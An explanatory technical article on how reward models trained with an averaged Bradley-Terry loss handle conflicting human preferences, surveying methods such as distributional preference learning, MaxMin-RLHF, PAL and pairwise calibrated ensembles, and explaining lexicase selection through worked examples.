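# Case-by-case selection instead of averaged loss when learning from conflicting preferences

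## Background: preference data, reward models and evolutionary selection

Developers of language models collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and train the models to produce more of the answers that people choose. This works less well when people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users to choose between an answer about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and an answer about something else. Low-income students tend to choose the Pell Grant answer, while high-income students, who make up most of the customers, choose the other. Everyone chooses honestly, but the company gets opposite labels for the same pair of answers and has no record of anyone's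 income.

Income is hidden context here, meaning a fact that influenced a preference but does not appear in the data. The instruction an annotator followed can also be hidden context. In one dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators looked for the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. If a developer pools the two parts, the data no longer show which instruction each annotator followed. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from robotics, in which a person's dominant hand determines the side from which they want a robot to pass them things.

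The usual training method averages the loss over all labels, so the larger group's preferences tend to determine the result. Lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computation, compares models on one label at a time, without averaging. Whether this protects the smaller group's preferences depends on details of both methods.

### Preference comparisons

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it and an annotator's choice between them. Developers ask for choices because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The chosen response may still be bad or even incorrect, because the annotator only compares it with the other response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces with five-point scales, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and eight-point scales that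 don't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these grades to "A" or "B" before training. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, so someone who discovers a conflict after collection can't cheaply collect all the data again with the missing context.

Many disagreements are more mundane than the one about the Pell Grant. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of pairs on which annotators disagreed, starting from 100 random examples from each of two datasets. Annotators differed over the length and organisation of answers, matters of taste, and refusals, including which of two ways of refusing was better.

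Opposite labels can also be noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and slight preferences were inconsistent enough that the researchers left them out of later tests. Still, an opposite label may come from a different kind of person or from the same person on a different day. You can't tell which from a single label, but in principle you can from a pattern over many comparisons. A low-income student will probably lean the same way on every question about paying for college, while a slip on one comparison doesn't help predict the next.

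### Reward models

Annotators cannot judge everything a language model might write, so developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into the reward.

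The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two rewards into a probability. If responses A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, while the response with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

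To train the model, the developer assigns each comparison a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. A gap of 3 in favor of that choice gives a loss of about 0.05, and the same gap against it gives a loss of about 3.05. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the averaged loss, which is the sum or mean of these losses over the whole dataset.

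The formula gives each response a single reward that is the same for everybody, so it can represent disagreement only as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as errors around a common truth. That is a fair description of a tired annotator's mistakes, but it is wrong for the Pell Grant, since no amount of further data would show that the low-income students had misjudged what they needed. Conflicting labels can also distort what reward models learn. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format.

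In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

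Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a response. KL measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors higher reward over staying close to that model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. With $\beta = 10$, a reward gap of 0.5 between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 148 in favor of the higher-scored one. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the finished system.

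A reward model can also rank responses without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the language model on the highest-reward responses, typically after generating 10 to 30 or more per prompt, according to Lambert. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

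RLHF is now one of several components of post-training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is the component that deals with style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and people are likely to disagree about these.

### Evolutionary algorithms and tournament selection

Developers normally train a reward model by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting one set of weights in the direction that lowers the averaged loss. An evolutionary algorithm needs no gradient and works with a population of candidates, which are often random at the start. It evaluates each candidate on a set of cases, selects some as parents, and creates the next generation by making random changes to copies of the parents or by combining two of them. It repeats these steps until progress stops or the budget runs out.

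Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues apply this loop to human comparisons in Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL). The candidates are either reward models or policies, which choose actions or write responses directly. Each comparison is a case, and a candidate passes it by ranking the two options as the annotator did. New candidates are made by adding Gaussian noise to the selected ones. For a language-model reward model with seven billion parameters, they vary only the last layer, which keeps the search small.

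Evaluation gives every candidate a whole row of scores, one per case. The common selection rules add up the row first. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and makes the one with the best total a parent. If the population has $P$ candidates without ties, and each tournament has $t$ entrants, the candidate with rank $i$ (1 being the best) becomes the parent with probability

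$$p(i) = \frac{(P-i+1)^t - (P-i)^t}{P^t}$$

The first term in the numerator counts the draws in which every entrant has rank $i$ or worse, and the second subtracts those in which every entrant is strictly worse. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, work this out for tournaments of seven in a population of 1,000. A candidate from the worse half of the population can win only if all seven entrants come from that half, which happens in about 0.8% of tournaments. For a candidate from the bottom tenth, the equivalent chance is about one in ten million. Tournament selection will therefore almost never pass on what such a candidate does well.

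La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, object that an average treats every case as equally informative. A candidate may be the only one that can handle a difficult case and still be eliminated because its average is poor. This matters less when the cases resemble each other. Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023), in *Particularity*, grant that in some applications success on one case is about as informative as success on any other, so a total discards little information. The cases in preference data from two groups are not equally informative in this way, so a total discards more.

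### Specialists, generalists and Pareto-optimality

This example uses the Pell Grant pair again, with one label from each group and three candidate reward models. The error on each case is the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Candidate | Reward of the grant response minus reward of the other | Error on case 1 (low-income student) | Error on case 2 (high-income student) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
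| A | +3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C | −3 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

A and C are specialists, each best on one case but poor on average. B is a generalist. It has the best average without being best on either case, so it would win any tournament against the other two. But B gets that average by giving both responses the same reward, so it passes neither case, and neither student gets the ranking they asked for.

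One candidate dominates another if its error is no higher on any case and lower on at least one. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate in the population dominates it. All three candidates in the table are Pareto-optimal. With only these two cases, every possible reward model would be, because lowering the error on one raises it on the other. Adding other cases can rule some candidates out. Suppose a third comparison sets a correct application deadline against a wrong one, and both groups choose the correct one. If a candidate D matches A on the first two cases but has a higher error on the third, A dominates it, so D is not Pareto-optimal. The criterion therefore excludes plain mistakes without settling the dispute over the grant.

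Specialists can look far worse than A and C. Helmuth and colleagues illustrate the term with two programs that should compute $x_1^2 - x_2$. The generalist is off by between 7 and 12 on all three test inputs. The specialist is off by 103 on one input, fails to run on another and receives a penalty of a million, and comes within 0.01 of the right answer on the third. Ranking by total error puts the generalist far ahead, though only the specialist comes close to the correct answer on any input.

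### The origin of lexicase selection

Lexicase selection comes from genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs. Each case is a test that pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. Lee Spector's *Assessment of problem modality by differential performance of lexicase selection* (2012), a preliminary report, addressed what Spector called modal problems, which require a program to do qualitatively different things in different circumstances. One example in the slides is a calculator that must work out perimeters, areas or volumes depending on which formula the user requests. Spector proposed choosing each parent by filtering the population on one test at a time, in random order. Researchers have since used the method in symbolic regression (the search for a formula that fits data), evolutionary robotics and other areas, as *An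 Exploration of Exploration* (2021) recounts.

### Passing through specialists, or keeping them

Spector wanted to end up with a single program, and the slides distinguish lexicase selection from ensemble methods on this ground, since ensembles combine several models. Specialists in the population were a means to that end because a program that handles only volumes may contain code that a descendant can use alongside code for areas. The tests on a calculator never contradict each other, so a program that passes all of them can exist.

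If preferences contradict each other, however, and the prompt does not reveal who is asking, no reward model can rank the grant response both above and below the other response. No descendant combines A and C and satisfies both students.

Serving a minority through case-by-case selection can mean that candidates that rank responses as the minority does become parents during the search, despite their poor totals, or that the final population still contains such a candidate for somebody to find and use. Success in the search does not guarantee this outcome, because random variation can spoil the offspring of a good specialist and later selections may favour other candidates. The developer can also discard the specialists at the end. La Cava and colleagues keep the errors separate throughout selection, but they return the program with the lowest mean squared error, so the final choice depends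 on the average. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues aim for a final set of policies that includes the best one for each group, without learning who belongs to which group.

Whether specialists are needed only during the search or also at its end depends on the conflict. Some preferences vary with context that the prompt supplies. If a student writes "my family can't pay for this", a single reward model could learn to rank the grant response higher for that student and lower for others. The search then needs specialists only as steps toward a model that serves everyone. When the context stays hidden, the minority needs its own candidate at the end. Most of the experimental evidence on lexicase selection comes from problems like the calculator, where one solution can handle every case, and few studies have tested it directly on human preferences.

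## What an averaged loss does to a minority, and how gradient training can be repaired

A developer who has labels from both groups of students will normally train one reward model on all the labels. A short calculation shows exactly what that model learns about the Pell Grant pair. The minority's votes do affect the reward model, and most of the damage comes afterwards, when the developer trains the chatbot to maximise the reward.

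### What the loss learns from a split vote

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. Let $d = r(a) - r(b)$ be the reward gap and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers $a$. Each label for $a$ adds $-\log \sigma(d)$ to the loss and each label for $b$ adds $-\log(1-\sigma(d))$, so the averaged loss is

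$$L(d) = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - q$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d) = q$, which means

$$d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With a 70/30 split, the gap is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of 0.7 and so matches the vote. The 30% also influenced the gap, because if everyone had chosen $a$, the loss would have kept pushing the gap towards infinity.

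But a policy that simply maximises the reward will always pick $a$, since any positive gap is enough. The 30% never get the response they chose. The same would happen to a minority of 49%, even though the gap would be only 0.04.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this by an amount that depends on $\beta$. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{\beta d}$, which here equals $(7/3)^\beta$. If the starting model writes both responses equally often, the trained model writes $b$ 30% of the time at $\beta = 1$, which is exactly its share of the vote. The figure falls to about 16% at $\beta = 2$, 1.4% at $\beta = 5$, and 0.02% at $\beta = 10$.

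Here $q$ is a share of labels, not of people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) mainly objects that a preference gets influence in proportion to how often it occurs in the dataset. If low-income students are 30% of the customers but supply 10% of the labels, they count as 10%.

### Several responses and the Borda count

A reward model must assign each possible response to a prompt one number, and these numbers must together fit all the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under hidden context, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response from the same set.

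The proof is a longer version of the derivative above. At the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals that response's average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any reward.

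An example from the same paper has three responses. The values are each response's true value to the annotators, who always choose the one they value more.

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| $b$ | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| $c$ | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Response $a$ has by far the highest average value, and it beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But $b$ beats $c$ with 90%, which gives $b$ a higher Borda count than $a$. If you fit Bradley-Terry rewards to these vote shares, $b$ scores about 0.15 above $a$, and a policy that maximises the reward gives everyone $b$, so the majority doesn't get its favourite. "The majority wins" is therefore exact for a single pair of responses but only a rough guide when there are more.

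Without $c$, $a$ wins again, by 0.41. The order of two responses can thus depend on which other responses the developer sampled. Halpern and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, consider this a practical problem for language models, whose samples often contain many near-copies of one answer. They also describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. This tendency will sometimes help a minority and sometimes not.

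Comparisons don't contain enough information for the developer to maximise average value instead, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with two imaginary populations. Everyone values response $a$ at 0. In one population, half the people value $b$ at 3 and half at −1; in the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split their votes evenly between $a$ and $b$, yet the average value of $b$ is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

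So in the Pell Grant example, no number of comparisons can reveal that the information matters enormously to one student and is a minor nuisance to another. Lexicase selection can't recover this difference either, because it works from the same choices. Averaging sometimes does no harm to the ordering. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every response, the Borda order and the order by average value are identical under mild conditions.

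### Majority votes before training

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several labels per pair but train only on the majority's choice. A 70/30 pair then enters the dataset as 100/0, and the 30% have no influence on the loss. With enough data, the resulting rewards follow the Copeland rule, which ranks a response higher the more rivals it beats in head-to-head majority votes. In the example with three responses, $a$ beats both rivals, so the same votes select $a$ if the developer takes majorities first and $b$ if the developer keeps every label.

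In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that a model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people on average rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

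The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings, each with a different way of handling disagreement. They fine-tuned seven language models on each set with Direct Preference Optimization, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of what the models then wrote. These are the pooled changes relative to models without fine-tuning:

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
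| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each pair and round | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, which is the result the paper emphasises. In the second row, averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, which matters more for the choice between averaging and selecting case by case. A developer who keeps every rating also still trains with an averaged loss, since Direct Preference Optimization sums the loss over all of them. So the study is decent evidence against majority voting but hardly any against averaging.

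I would also discount the last row, because raters fully agreed on only about 15% of pairs, which left those models with much less training data.

The study measured toxicity, not whether people in a minority got the responses they preferred. Its results suggest that coarse labels lose useful information. When every rating was kept, models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for models trained on the same ratings collapsed into two categories.

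### Visible and hidden context

In the calculations so far, nothing in the prompt revealed who the annotator was. When the prompt does reveal it, a model trained on an averaged loss can learn opposite preferences. Suppose 90% of students who write that their family can't pay for college choose the grant response, while only 10% of other students do. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart minimises its loss with a gap of +2.2 for the first kind and −2.2 for the second. This holds however rare the first kind is, because the best gap for one prompt doesn't depend on the votes on another.

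This preference is specific to a context and need not be a minority preference, since nearly everyone in that situation may agree. A real reward model can still get it wrong if it was trained on too few such prompts. More data about that situation or a better model would then fix the problem, and replacing the averaged loss may not help.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the prompts in Anthropic's pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data often revealed which objective the labels followed. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. Reward models learned this difference and ranked responses by harmlessness or helpfulness accordingly. To make the objective a hidden context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective.

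When the context is hidden from the reward model, no single scalar reward can rank the pair correctly for both groups, whether gradient descent or an evolutionary algorithm produced it. Averaging determines which group gets the wrong ranking, but any other rule for choosing a single reward model would also rank the pair incorrectly for one group.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on the loss. For reward models that are linear in some features of the text, they compare the parameters $\phi^*$ fitted to everybody with the parameters $\phi_u^*$ that fit group $u$:

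$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from other groups'. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences differ more. A second theorem extends the bound to the final policy.

Their experiments with groups of users simulated by GPT-4 fit the log-odds calculation well. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it was 42.0%. Most of the drop had occurred by two to one, as one would expect if a modest lead in votes determines which response gets the higher reward and further votes mostly widen the gap between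 the two rewards.

Another of their experiments is a better case against averaging. In simulated preferences about film reviews, 80% of the annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A short positive review would have satisfied everyone, but a small language model trained on the pooled labels wrote positive reviews that were too long. The single reward gave brevity too little weight, and a different training objective could have given it more.

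### Distributional preference learning

Several groups of researchers have tried to repair the problem without giving up gradient descent. The method that asks least of the data is distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the simplest version it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a comparison in which the annotator preferred $a$ to $b$ is

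$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed reward values. Neither needs group labels or annotator identifiers, and each produces a single model.

The spread can help detect conflicting preferences. The researchers calculate the share of the variation in reward that the visible text accounts for. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when they pooled the two. A developer could run the same check on a dataset with no record of its context.

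They also used the spread to rank answers more cautiously, and tested this on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The ten-value version did so for 32.1% when they ranked answers by the mean, and for 13.4% when they ranked by the 0.01 quantile, which is close to the worst plausible reward. With the quantile ranking, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

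This caution protects people from responses that some annotators strongly reject, but it doesn't necessarily give a minority the responses it wants. If most students dislike the grant response, its worst case is poor, so a cautious system may avoid it. The loss also treats the rewards of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws, so the model doesn't learn whether the people who like one response also like the other. The paper gives no guarantee for minorities and doesn't establish when the estimated distributions are accurate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compare POPL with this method.

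### Separate rewards for known groups

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, the obvious repair is to train a separate reward model for each group, but a small group may not have supplied enough labels for that. *PAFO* (2026) also produces one reward model per group, but it first trains a model on everyone's data and then fine-tunes it on the minority's comparisons alone, so the minority's model starts with whatever the groups have in common. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) makes its change later, while the language model itself is being trained. It measures each response's reward relative to the rewards of its own preference group, so that responses for one group aren't rated poorly merely because another group's rewards are higher.

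Such methods depend on groups whose members want similar things, and demographic groups may not meet this condition. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, ethnicity or political orientation, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for liberal annotators, for example, would still average over a lot of disagreement.

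### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from annotators' choices. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, requires the number of groups and a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts all of that annotator's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, every user was in the right group after the fourth round.

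The developer then trains one policy for all the groups. At each step the algorithm calculates the policy's average reward under each group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise it. The algorithm thus tries to maximise $\min_u F_u(\pi)$, where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ for group $u$. Training again includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

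MaxMin-RLHF works well when the groups' wishes are compatible. On the film reviews, it produced text that was both positive and short. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 50 prompts. In one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward, with ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, won 55.1% by the first group's standards but only 45.1% by the second's, so this training had made the model worse by the minority's standards. The exact figures are uncertain with only 50 prompts, but single-reward training on unbalanced data also did poorly for the minority in the other two pairs of groups.

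When two groups' preferences contradict each other, a single policy can only compromise. Suppose one group values response $a$ at 1 and response $b$ at 0, and the other group values them the opposite way. A policy that writes $a$ with probability $p$, and $b$ otherwise, gives the first group an expected value of $p$ and the second $1-p$. The smaller of these is largest at $p = 1/2$, where each group gets its preferred response half the time, whether the minority is 30% of users or 1%. Some people will find this fair, and others will object that it lets a tiny group determine half of the answers.

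Deciding which group is worst off is also technically difficult. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward. The comparison therefore depends on how the developer scales the rewards, which the preference data don't determine.

Later papers criticize the training itself. *MPO* (2025) describes it as unstable and resource-intensive, since it needs several reward models and then reinforcement learning. *APPA* (2026) objects that each update uses only the worst-off group and discards what the others could contribute. *APPA* instead weights every group at every step and adjusts the weights during training, aiming to raise the average and the minimum together.

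### Placing each annotator among prototypes

People don't always fall neatly into groups. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, allow for people in between. They build on the ideal point model from psychology, in which every person has a favourite point in some space and prefers whichever item lies closer to it. PAL learns a space for prompts and responses together with a small number $K$ of prototype points. Each annotator's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes:

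$$a^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} p_k, \qquad w_k^{(i)} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} = 1$$

Everyone shares the prototypes $p_k$ and the space, and only the weights $w^{(i)}$ are specific to annotator $i$. Training requires annotator identifiers but no group labels. When a new user arrives, the developer estimates that user's weights from some of their comparisons and keeps everything else fixed. The result is a single model whose rewards can differ from person to person.

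PAL does very well when the disagreement is large and regular. One test added colour filters to a dataset of image preferences, so that two groups of simulated users preferred different filters. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a model that assumed one shared preference. On real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the gain almost vanished. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

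Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement because annotators often follow strict instructions about what counts as good, so their labels mostly reflect the instructions. In the training split of the original image dataset, annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had judged. This explanation is plausible, but the summaries could also contain disagreements that PAL failed to find. In simulations, extra prototypes reduced accuracy when each user had supplied too few comparisons. The support for PAL comes from these experiments, not from a theorem about minorities.

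One successor to this idea, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), learns a set of basic reward functions and gives each annotator a personal mixture of them. It treats these personal reward models as potential jurors.

### Reward ensembles that match the vote

All the methods that recover groups or individuals from choices need to know which labels came from the same person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without this, but they need several votes on each pair. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and ask that the weighted share of models preferring $a$ to $b$ match the share of annotators who do. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of models and $p^*$ the share of annotators, the set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

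$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses. For the 70/30 pair, two models with weights 0.7 and 0.3 would do. Each model can then train its own policy, so one of the policies would write the response that the 30% chose.

The set of models needn't be large. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and use their true reward functions with equal weights, the expected squared error on any pair is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 models are enough to bring it down to 0.01. The argument only proves that a good set exists, since nobody can observe the true reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. In practice, the researchers add one model at a time, train it on the error left by the earlier ones,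 and then readjust all the weights.

They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair, three using human annotators and one using model-based scores. Sets of only two to four reward models matched held-out votes better than the best possible single deterministic model, which always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models. The deterministic baseline represents what happens when something maximises a single model's reward. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split correctly, as the first calculation showed, and loses the split only when its reward is maximised.

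How much protection a minority gets depends on $\varepsilon$. On pairs that split 90/10, a single model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so a developer who accepts an average error of 0.01 may end up with no model for the 10%. If the groups disagree on only one pair in ten, and the majority's model is right about the rest, its average error is 0.001. Removing "outlier" models, which disagree with the population unusually often, provably does little harm to calibration. But a model that faithfully represents a small minority also disagrees with the population often, so the pruning may remove it.

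Even a perfectly calibrated set of models may not include one that represents a real group. Suppose 30% of annotators are in the minority on one question and 30% on another. The vote shares are the same whether these are the same people or two groups with no members in common. A calibrated set could therefore match both votes with models that each take the minority's side on only one question. If low-income students were in the minority on both, no model in the set would represent them on both questions.

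*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a starker example for predictions about groups. In one of two equally large groups, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages is wrong about both groups but still predicts the overall 50/50 split perfectly.

Annotator identifiers can help if each person has labelled enough. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trains ensembles to predict the distribution of annotators' labels on subjective tasks such as recognising abusive language. Its best version reduced prediction error (cross-entropy) by up to 78% compared with a single model trained on the same split labels. Tying ensemble members to particular annotators helped on datasets where each annotator had supplied many labels, but made results worse where it left each member with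 too little data. These models predict labels and do not serve as rewards, so the gain may not carry over to a trained chatbot.

| Method | Information needed beyond the choices | Output | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | None | One reward model with a spread for each response | Why a single reward follows the Borda count; no guarantee for a minority |
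| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotator identifiers and the number of groups | One reward model per group, one policy | Why a single reward fails; the objective favours the worst-off group |
| PAL | Annotator identifiers and the number of prototypes | One model with rewards for each person | Support from experiments |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several votes per pair | A small set of reward models | A small calibrated set exists; it need not match real groups |

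A developer with one label per pair and no annotator identifiers can use only the first of these methods, which doesn't produce a separate model for the minority. Lexicase selection can also work with such data, and it keeps several models. But with either method, the developer can't tell which minority choices belong together unless something else connects the comparisons, such as a reward model simple enough that a preference on one question carries over to the next.

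## How to select candidates one preference at a time

Lexicase selection replaces the averaged loss with a series of filters. It needs a table of errors with one row per candidate and one column per case, but no information about groups or annotators. One selection event chooses one parent as follows:

1. Put the whole population in a pool.
2. Draw a case at random from those not yet used in this event.
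3. Find the lowest error on that case among the candidates in the pool, and remove every candidate with a higher error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate is left or the cases run out. If several candidates are left, pick one of them at random.

The next event starts with the whole population and a new random order. The same candidate can win many events. The events continue until there are enough parents for the next generation.

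The first case has the most influence because it filters the whole population, while later cases filter only the candidates that remain. If the order were fixed, the same case would come first in every selection event, and the candidates that do best on it would always win. Shuffling gives every case a chance to come first. La Cava and colleagues add that the order also changes how difficult a case is, since nearly all the candidates in a small, unusual pool may fail a case that most of the population passes.

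In the Pell Grant example with three reward models, A wins whenever the low-income student's comparison comes first, and C wins whenever the high-income student's does. B never wins, even though it has the best average.

### Spector's five programs

Spector's original 2012 paper on lexicase selection contains a slightly larger example, for which La Cava and colleagues calculated the selection probabilities. Five programs have these errors on four cases:

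| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average error | Chance under lexicase | Chance in a tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The lexicase column can be worked out by hand. Each case comes first a quarter of the time:

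| First case | Programs left | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 | Case 2 leaves program 4, case 4 leaves program 5, and case 3 removes neither. Each wins half the time. |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Case 1 leaves program 4, case 3 leaves program 3, and case 4 leaves program 1. Each of these wins a third of the time. |
| 3 | 3 | Program 3 wins immediately. |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | Case 2 or 3 leaves program 1, and case 1 leaves program 5. Program 1 wins two thirds of the time. |

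Program 1 therefore wins with probability $\frac14\cdot\frac13 + \frac14\cdot\frac23 = \frac14$. Program 3 gets $\frac14 + \frac14\cdot\frac13 = \frac13$, and programs 4 and 5 each get $\frac14\cdot\frac12 + \frac14\cdot\frac13 = \frac{5}{24}$, or about 0.21.

Program 2 ties for the best average, but it passes the first filter only if case 2 comes first. Programs 1, 3 and 4 then remain in the pool with it, and at least one of them beats it on each remaining case. Program 2 is a compromise candidate, close to the best on every case but never the sole best. No other program dominates it, which shows that a Pareto-optimal candidate can have no chance of becoming a parent.

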